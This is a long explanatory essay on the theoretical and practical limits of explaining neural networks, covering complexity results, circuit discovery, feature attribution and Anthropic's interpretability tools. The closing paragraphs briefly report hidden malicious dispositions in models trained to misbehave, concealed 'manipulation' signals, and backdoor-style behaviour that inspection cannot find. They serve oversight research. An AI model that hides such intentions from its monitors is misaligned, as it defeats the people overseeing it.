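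The same weakness affects an earlier result. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats both the model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs. Under the paper's Complexity Gap Theorem, an explanation whose Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant must differ from the model on at least one input. The proof is that if the two never differed, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. The model's complexity would then be no higher than the explanation's, which contradicts the starting assumption.

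"At least one input" is a very weak guarantee, since one misjudged loan in a billion would satisfy it. The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest possible program for the model's behaviour, which may be much shorter than the file of weights. For example, a network with billions of weights that had only learned to copy its input could be explained completely in one sentence.

Rao does try to show that the errors can be large. According to one theorem, if a function gives a random yes or no to each input, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated, because an explanation that lists 60% of the answers and guesses "yes" for the rest is wrong on only about 20%. The argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, so Rao is still right that pure randomness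 cannot be summarised. But a network that performs well on cases it has never seen must have learned some pattern, so random functions are a poor model of it.

Rao argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs for smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually with their inputs. Rao divides the space of inputs into a grid and stores one value for each box. With twenty facts about each applicant and ten divisions for each fact, there are 10²⁰ boxes. This shows that an explanation of that length is enough, not that it is necessary. A score that depends on only two of the facts needs a hundred boxes. Rao's separate lower bound on the length grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

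Other results in the paper are more encouraging about partial explanations. A smooth score barely changes close to a given applicant, so an explanation with a single number, such as "people very similar to you score about 0.79", can be accurate. Real data also tend to fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 measurements vary in only about ten independent ways, the exponent in the length of an explanation falls from 1,000 to ten, as long as the explanation only has to be right on average over realistic cases.

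### Short rules that take a long time to run

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang also list as a limitation. They note that current language and image models reuse the same weights many times, so they do even more calculation than one would expect from the number of weights. A text could count as a short, complete explanation under their definitions and still be useless to a person who would need centuries to work through it.

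This claim relates to computational irreducibility, an idea associated with the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. Wiles, in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*, describes irreducible processes as ones that nobody can predict or speed up. An example is a long row of black and white cells in which each cell changes colour at every step according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. The rule may fit in one sentence, but the only way to learn what the row looks like after a million steps may be to carry out every step.

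Wolfram has applied the idea to machine learning. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) summarises his view as being that requiring a learning system to be understandable would deny it the power of irreducible processes. But an irreducible process can have a short explanation, so irreducibility does not rule one out. The one-sentence rule and the starting colours determine everything the row of cells will ever do. Wiles stresses that the length of a description and the possibility of a shortcut are different limits. Irreducibility would explain why someone with a complete explanation of a network might still have to run it to find out what it does.

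That would be a real obstacle to understanding, since a person could not step through the calculation in reasonable time. For many purposes the obstacle would be mild, because running a trained network on a given input takes little compute. It would matter more to someone who wanted to know in advance how the network behaves on all inputs. Even then, people can often prove something about an irreducible process without predicting all of it. For example, if the rule leaves a white cell white whenever both its neighbours are white, an all-white row will stay white forever. The argument also needs evidence that the useful parts of a trained network's calculation are irreducible, and the general idea of irreducibility doesn't provide it.

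### The argument from expert systems

Unlike Suzuki and Wang's mathematical argument, Cheng's own argument is based on the history of expert systems, the programs that dominated AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules. Cheng argues that any set of human-readable rules that fully described a large language model would be equivalent to an expert system. But decades of experience have shown that expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are precisely the ones that rules cannot capture.

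The history shows only that people failed to write good enough rules by hand, not that no such rules exist. If researchers extracted a set of rules from a language model that matched it on every input, those rules would form an expert system as capable as the model, and the premise that expert systems are always weaker would be false. To rule this out, Cheng would have to show that the rules must be too long for anyone to read, which would require something like the quadrilemma.

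The conclusion also goes further than the argument. Even if a proof showed that no set of rules captures everything a model can do, rules might still capture some of its valuable abilities. Cheng replies in effect that rules capture only what expert systems could already do, which proved insufficient. But those abilities could still be valuable even if they are insufficient on their own.

According to Cheng, a deeper reason rules fail is that skill involves continuous, interdependent quantities, whereas rules and language are discrete. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the wear on his blade, and the best value of each depends on the others. Yet short equations describe many systems of this kind, including planets that pull on one another. A neural network on a digital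 computer is also itself discrete, because its numbers have limited precision.

Cheng argues that machines couldn't supply a complete explanation any more than people could. In Cheng's view, a language model couldn't fully explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from describing itself completely, and a larger model would also need explaining. But Gödel's theorem is about what a formal system can prove. It doesn't stop a program from containing a full description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own code. The need to explain the larger model is also less of a problem than it seems, because people could test its explanation against the smaller model's behaviour without understanding how the larger one arrived at it.

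### What regulators should assume

Suzuki and Wang conclude that governments and companies should assume, when designing AI governance, that explanations will always be incomplete. Rao reaches a similar view through a trilemma in which no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The proof measures error by the worst case, so a single wrongly explained input counts in full, however rare it is. That may suit a system where one failure could kill people. For most lending decisions, a regulator would care more about how often an explanation is wrong and for whom, and by that measure the trilemma doesn't follow. Rao recommends that regulators specify the purpose of an explanation, the inputs it must cover and the error they will tolerate.

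The premise seems sound for general language models. A complete explanation of one would have to include a vast number of separate facts, so a complete explanation that people could read from beginning to end, which a regulator might demand, almost certainly doesn't exist. The case for applying the premise to all AI is much weaker. The theorem doesn't show that a model with twenty named inputs and a yes-or-no output lacks a short complete explanation, and a supervisor who assumed that none exists might approve an opaque model where a readable one would perform equally well.

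Suzuki and Wang also write that explanations will continue to be "unfaithful", but an incomplete explanation can still be faithful. The theorem does not excuse a bank for telling an applicant that her debt led to the refusal if the model relied on her postcode. A regulator who wants to know whether a model treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk can still insist on a correct answer, if someone can find it.

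## How hard it is to find a correct explanation

A refused applicant may only want to know which two or three facts on her form decided the outcome. Even an answer that short can take impractically long to find, and it can be hard to tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct.

### Sufficient reasons and circuits

A sufficient reason is a set of input facts that guarantees the model's output, whatever the other facts are. Suppose the bank uses its simple rule about debt and missed payments instead of the network. An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 30,000 and has missed two payments fails both parts of the rule. Her missed payments are a sufficient reason for the refusal, because no change in income or debt would reverse it. Her income and debt together are another, because they would lead to a refusal even if she had never missed a payment.

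*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which such a reason can be minimal. It is subset-minimal if dropping any of its facts would make it insufficient, which is true of both reasons here. It is cardinally minimal if no other sufficient reason has fewer facts, and only the missed payments qualify.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for a particular behaviour. It is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when all other components are switched off. In the strictest sense, a minimal circuit is the smallest sufficient circuit, either for one given input or for every possible input.

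The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to try every subset of components. With 100 components, there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Starting with the smallest subsets helps if a small circuit exists, since only about 79 million subsets contain five or fewer components. But a network with a million neurons has about 8 × 10²⁷ subsets of five neurons.

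### Searches without a shortcut

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this explosion. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks like the toy loan scorer and are also components of large language models. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, even for a single input. In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would also yield fast algorithms for many scheduling and routing problems, which researchers have sought for decades without success, so most computer scientists believe that none exists.

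A circuit that works for every input is even harder to find, because each candidate circuit requires another search for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on a test dataset often stop matching it on other inputs.

The difficulty remains even if developers keep the network to few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and the circuit has few neurons. The number of candidate circuits grows with the fifth power of the network's size for circuits of five neurons and with the tenth power for circuits of ten, and no algorithm's running time is likely to avoid this kind of growth in general. Settling for a nearly minimal circuit doesn't help either, because no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes.

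Some other questions about circuits are just as hard, but a few are easy. The answers below apply to a network's behaviour on given inputs, and each "no" depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

| What someone wants to find | Is there a fast algorithm for every network? |
|---|---|
| The smallest set of neurons that reproduces the output alone | No |
| The smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output | No |
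| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | No |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given group | Only if the group is small |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose | Yes |
| Neurons that respond strongly to every input on one list and to none on another | Yes |

A sufficient circuit with at least one indispensable neuron is called quasi-minimal, and it is simple to find. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one usually does not, so removing the neurons one by one, in any order, must at some point make the output wrong. By repeatedly halving the stretch in which that point must lie, a program can find such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of other neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular kind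 of automated search, which deletes components one at a time if the behaviour barely changes, is well suited to this easier problem and unlikely to solve the hard ones.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These worst-case results may not carry over to trained networks, because a hardness proof typically encodes a difficult puzzle in the weights of a specially built network, so that finding the circuit also solves the puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues do rule out fast algorithms that fail in only a small number of cases, but they count those cases over all possible networks, and trained ones may be a tiny and unusual fraction of them. Many of the proofs also require a circuit that matches the output exactly, and they leave open whether allowing small differences would make the search easier.

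Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experimental evidence suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't match the network. Poor methods could equally explain these results. Adolfi and colleagues also show that searches for circuits on a single input can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so that a formula comes out true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet existing software handles many large cases well.

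Exhaustive search can also work if the components are large and the circuit is tiny. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined six small language models on one grammatical task. Each model had 144 attention heads, which move information between words, so there were 10,296 possible pairs. In five of the models, exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer, and in the sixth no pair was. Searching for a pair of individual neurons in a large model would take far more computation.

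Difficult cases need not arise by accident, however: under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately hidden behaviour cannot be found by any efficient inspection.

### One applicant or all of them

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for some models that people consider readable. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Barceló and others that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. Adolfi and colleagues showed that it remains NP-hard for a network with only one hidden layer between its input and output.

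This difficulty matters little when the form is short enough. If a bank asks 20 yes-or-no questions, there are only 1,048,576 ways to fill in the form. A computer can store the network's answer to each one and check every candidate reason against the list. With 100 questions, there are about 10^30 ways to fill in the form, far too many to store.

Another drawback of sufficient reasons is that they require certainty. One bizarre combination of the remaining facts can disqualify a reason, so those that qualify may include almost everything on the form. Researchers therefore often look for a set of facts that makes the answer, say, 95% likely. This makes the search harder, because adding a fact can make an explanation worse. Suppose the bank refuses 60% of all applicants but only 30% of those with a guarantor. For a refused applicant who has a guarantor, adding that fact to an empty explanation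 lowers the probability of refusal from 60% to 30%. As a result, a program that drops facts one at a time may get stuck with a set that is larger than necessary.

Bassan and colleagues proved that this problem does not arise when the explanation covers a whole population. Averaged over all applicants, knowing another fact never makes the model's answer less predictable. A program can therefore find a subset-minimal explanation fast (in polynomial time) for any model that itself runs fast, given a fixed dataset of past applicants. If the facts are independent of one another, it can also find an explanation whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For a single applicant, both tasks remain hard when the model is a neural network, and there is no bounded approximation to the smallest explanation.

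This is a problem for a right to explanation, because an applicant wants to know what decided her own case, and that is the hard question. A bank could efficiently tell its regulator which facts usually settle the model's decisions, with a guarantee that the answer is correct, but it couldn't always do the same for her. The population-wide answer can also leave out important facts. A set of facts that predicts 95% of decisions may omit a foreign birthplace, even if birthplace decides most of the remaining 5%.

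### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation tools, avoid the search by giving each fact a number. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and finds the weighted sum of the facts that best matches the resulting scores. The weights are the explanation. They describe how the model treats applications close to the original, so they can mislead an applicant who wants to know the effect of a larger change.

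SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, usually past applicants. It replaces their facts with hers one at a time and records how the average score changes. Suppose past applicants average 0.5 and she scores 0.8. If her debt goes in first, the average rises to 0.7, and adding her income brings it to 0.8. If her income goes in first, the average rises to 0.65, and adding her debt raises it by the other 0.15. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so debt gets (0.2 + 0.15)/2, or 0.175, and income gets 0.125. These add up to 0.3, the difference between her score and the past applicants' average. With many facts there are too many combinations to try, so the software samples them.

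### One attribution, two kinds of advice

A positive number for debt looks like advice to reduce it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail badly. The following example, with debt as the only input, shows how. Past applicants fall equally into four levels of debt, and two models give them these risk scores:

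| Debt | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Score in model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models have an average score of 0.5 and give 0.8 to an applicant who owes 30,000, so SHAP assigns her debt +0.3 in both. If the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.7, paying off 10,000 would get her the loan under model B but would raise her score to 0.9 under model A. She can't tell from the attribution which model the bank uses.

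The theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline average. Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness, but it doesn't mean that the attributions explain the model completely. Second, if a model adds up a separate effect for each fact, the attribution of a fact must depend only on that fact's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the case in question. The theorem does not cover LIME.

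Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether a model's score rises or falls with debt near the applicant. Call the probability of correctly recognising a rising score the specificity, and the probability of correctly recognising a falling one the sensitivity. Each is the worst result over all the models in question. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. As in the table, the proof starts with any behaviour near the applicant and adjusts the model's scores far from the applicant to give the attribution any chosen value. The class of models must be flexible enough to allow this adjustment, and neural networks of moderate size are. SHAP gives the right answer for a model that is a plain weighted sum.

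The theorem requires a method to succeed on every model, so a few contrived models could be enough to make it fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also averaged over a family of very simple curves, and the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

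The +0.3 still correctly compares her score with the average, but she wanted to know what would happen if she paid off some debt. The bank can find out by entering 20,000 as her debt and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, stating the question exactly and then querying the model until the answer is clear. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs, if its output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach suits a loan form much better than a photograph.

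### More than one correct answer

A correct explanation may not be the only one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses this problem for rankings of input facts that carry overlapping information, such as total debt and monthly repayments. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one relying more on debt and the other on repayments. A faithful ranking would put debt first for one model and repayments first for the other, so it can't also be stable, meaning the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two facts unranked. A bank could reasonably give a customer that answer, but it doesn't show which fact the model in use relies on more.

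Circuits can be ambiguous even within a single network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network with six neurons and two inputs, which record whether each of two boxes on a form is ticked. Neuron 1 is on if the second box is ticked, neurons 2 and 3 if the first is, and neurons 4 and 5 if exactly one is. Neuron 6 is always off. The network outputs "yes" if an odd number of neurons are on. Neurons 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do 4 and 5, so the output is "yes" exactly when the second box is ticked.

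Neuron 1 alone reproduces this behaviour, which would suggest that the network copies the second box. Neurons 2 and 4 together also reproduce it, by combining the first box with whether the boxes differ. These two circuits share no neurons and calculate the output differently, yet both match the network on every input. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't show which explanation is right. In the full network, switching off any one of neurons 1 to 5 changes the output for some inputs, so testing neurons by removing them would implicate all five.

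Networks trained on the same task can also develop different circuits. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A bank that retrains its model can't assume that the earlier explanation still applies, even if the model performs just as well.

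Input-output tests may not distinguish between rival mechanisms. He and colleagues built a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any. Both respond to each input with exactly the same output probabilities after a fixed delay, so no number of input-output tests can tell them apart. Also recording a single internal neuron gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct mechanism after about 17 trials.

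They generalise this into a minimum number of trials needed to establish a claim. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no experiment of that kind can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error probability of α takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average, which is about 30 when α is 5% and D is 0.1. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, so checking a specific claim can be feasible even where finding the best circuit is not. But certifying that a circuit is sufficient doesn't show that it is the only sufficient one, as the six-neuron network illustrates.

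### Circuits with proofs

Most methods for finding circuits test them on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. They feed the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, and use the verifier to check whether any input in the region could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the full network, their program removes one component at a time and restores it if the proof fails.

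They tried this on the kind of image classifiers that researchers use to compare verifiers. The regions were small neighbourhoods around given images. The components were single neurons for the handwritten digits and filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) for the other tasks. For comparison, they ran the same search with sampled inputs, which took under a third of a second on average.

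| Images | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proven | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

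All the proven circuits held throughout their regions, while most of the sampled ones failed somewhere in theirs. The much stronger guarantee required only a few extra components.

Setting everything outside the circuit to zero is a somewhat arbitrary test, because those components might never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also searched for circuits that match the network for every set of values the outside components can take on inputs from the region. Finding one took between 3 and 90 minutes on average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by standard methods, which set the outside components to zero or to their averages, passed this test.

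A search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. In the six-neuron network, it might stop at neurons 1, 2 and 3, because removing any one of them breaks the match, even though removing 2 and 3 together would not. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees and the values allowed outside it cover a wide enough range. Under those conditions, adding components never breaks a match, so the search ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

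They can sometimes also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. Their program looks for groups of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one member, and these groups set a minimum size. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, so it had found the smallest possible circuit for these networks despite the worst-case results.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and expect their method to reach larger networks only as verifiers improve. The guarantee also covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and other circuits may satisfy it too. A developer who receives 16 neurons and a proof knows that the neurons reproduce the network's output in those neighbourhoods, but someone still has to work out what they compute.

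## Reverse engineering trained language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a network's calculations into terms people understand, mostly without formal proofs. They split a trained model's activity into features, work out what each one represents, and trace how the features affect one another. They then check their explanation by intervening in the model as it runs.

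### Splitting activity into features

If a layer holds more features than neurons, reading its neurons one by one won't get far. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on recordings of the layer's activity. Its encoder turns the neuron values, x, into a longer list of feature activations, a. Its decoder tries to rebuild the neuron values from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

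x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. Each column of W_dec is the pattern of neuron values that one feature contributes. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real neuron values and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when many features are active at once. Researchers choose λ, but they don't specify which features the autoencoder should learn.

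In the loan network with three features in two neurons, the penalty makes training favour features that match the entries on the form. A form with only a guarantor gives neuron values of (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild these values perfectly with two uninformative features, "first neuron down" at 0.5 and "second neuron up" at 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. With one feature for the guarantor's whole pattern, it needs only a single activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. The same holds for a move abroad.

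The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is active. When a single feature is present at full strength, the loss for an activation *a* is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9 instead of 1. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a modified design because of side effects of this penalty, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

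Some activity is always left over, partly because the list of features is too short. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If that guess is right, the company had found about 3% of them at most.

Nobody has a correct list of the features a real language model uses, so it is also hard to know whether the features an autoencoder finds are among them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. The percentage could be higher or lower for a real model, but this was a fair test of what the method is supposed to do.

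### Naming a feature and testing the name

Researchers label a feature by collecting passages in which it is strongly active and looking for what the passages have in common. They also check which next words the feature makes more likely. Features in early layers often respond to one particular word, and those in late layers often make one particular next word more likely. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label. A language model can draft the labels, though Anthropic's researchers generally found human labels more reliable.

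Addition is a rare case in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could check a feature's label completely, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In *Circuit Tracing*, they report that they had made numerous mistakes by relying on text examples alone. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", since a 5 tended to follow it. But it was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so it would not be active for 7 plus 8. They ask how much worse such errors must be among dozens of slightly different kinds of refusal, for which there is no complete list of cases.

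Features may also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve. Sometimes a narrow feature replaces part of a general one, so that the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An inspector who relied on the general feature would miss New York.

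Researchers test a label by raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label. When Anthropic raised the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A result like this shows that the feature can affect the output in the expected direction, but not that the label covers everything the feature responds to. Raising the activation far above the levels the model produces by itself may also have effects that never occur in normal use.

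### A replacement model with corrections

To explain a model's answer, researchers need more than a list of features. They also need to know how features in one layer affect features in later layers. These effects pass through the model's neurons, which makes them hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder's feature typically combines extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. They used transcoders instead. A transcoder predicts a neuron layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's calculation, whereas an autoencoder only copies the activity.

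Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version that spans layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each fragment of text, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Each transcoder feature reads the list at one layer and helps predict what the neurons add there and at every later layer. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but the penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, which reduces the tendency to underestimate the activity of strong features.

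Replacing the neurons with these features produces a *replacement model*, which researchers can study more easily than the original. To test how closely such models match the original, Ameisen and colleagues took an 18-layer research model and looked at words it predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model made the same top prediction in 50% of cases.

A copy of a language model built with transcoders is too inaccurate to explain one particular answer, so researchers build a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer, they measure how far the transcoder's prediction is from the real output and add the difference back as an error term. They also keep the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws information from. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this isn't evidence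 that it works in the same way, because the corrections force the match.

Once attention is fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from all its sources. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, because nobody knows what produced them.

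Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that contribute little to the output. In one graph, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes kept, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from known sources rather than from error terms or deleted nodes. Researchers then group similar features by hand. A person can follow the final diagram, but it omits much of the original graph, which was already incomplete.

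### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might work out the state first and then the capital. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph with 30 million available features to find out which.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the name of a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't depend on the "Texas" step, so the model seems to use the multi-step method and the shortcut at once.

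Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas. The prompt still said Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento".

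The swap is some evidence that opacity is a gap in present knowledge, because a shortcut from Dallas to Austin could not by itself explain why the model answered Sacramento.

Other predictions have been less exact. For 36 + 59, Haiku has one route that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the estimate but found the last digit by adding 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

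Some successful tests are also weaker than they look. The standard intervention holds the altered features in place up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a mechanism exists, but it makes the match look better than it would on average.

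### How much the graphs explain

No single percentage measures how much of a model researchers understand. The results from March 2025 answer several narrower questions:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding the neurons' output | 18-layer research model | 11.5% |
| Error in rebuilding the neurons' output | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Same top prediction from the replacement model, without corrections | 18-layer research model | 50% |
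| Influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt, in one example | 18-layer research model | 61% |
| Prompts that gave "satisfying insight" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

The last figure is a rough personal estimate by Lindsey and colleagues. They add that they published cases where their method worked, and that even these findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

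Longer chains of reasoning are harder to trace because errors accumulate, even if each step is equally well understood. In the example with 61%, the completeness score was 0.80, so about a fifth of the input to important nodes came from error terms. If error terms supplied a fifth of the input at each step, an account of two steps would cover 64% of the influence, and an account of five steps would cover 33%.

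A larger set of features reduces the reconstruction error, but it doesn't solve the faithfulness problem. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original 18-layer model and in its corrected copy. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew from layer to layer, and the match was slightly worse with larger sets of features. A transcoder can learn to produce the right numbers through a different computation from the original model's, and adding features gives it more ways to do so.

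The graphs also omit how the model computes its attention patterns. For example, Haiku picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because something has marked B as correct. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the attention patterns involved in that step are frozen.

Another failure matters more for safety. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program that searches for passwords. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and handled unusual text badly. People who attack a model deliberately choose unusual inputs, so the method may fail most often on the inputs a supervisor most wants to understand.

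Outside groups can at least check this work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the circuit tracing on other models.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They look for the concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does, rather than trying to account for all of its activity.

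Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what would happen if someone slightly changed the activity in a middle layer. For each layer, they calculate how such a change would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J. To read the activity h at some point in a new text, they calculate

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

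Here norm rescales the values, W_U is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for each word, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words form the readout. In a single text, a pattern might raise a word's score for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging over a thousand prompts leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the model say the word.

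When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. But the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The researchers call the patterns behind such words the J-space and compare it to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

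The J-space also affects what the model does. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" appears in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

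Developers can use the lens to assess a model for dangerous tendencies. In such evaluations, the words "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readout even when the model's answers expressed nothing like them explicitly. Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that researchers had trained to misbehave. They found "secretly" and "trick" in the readout of a model disposed to write malicious code.

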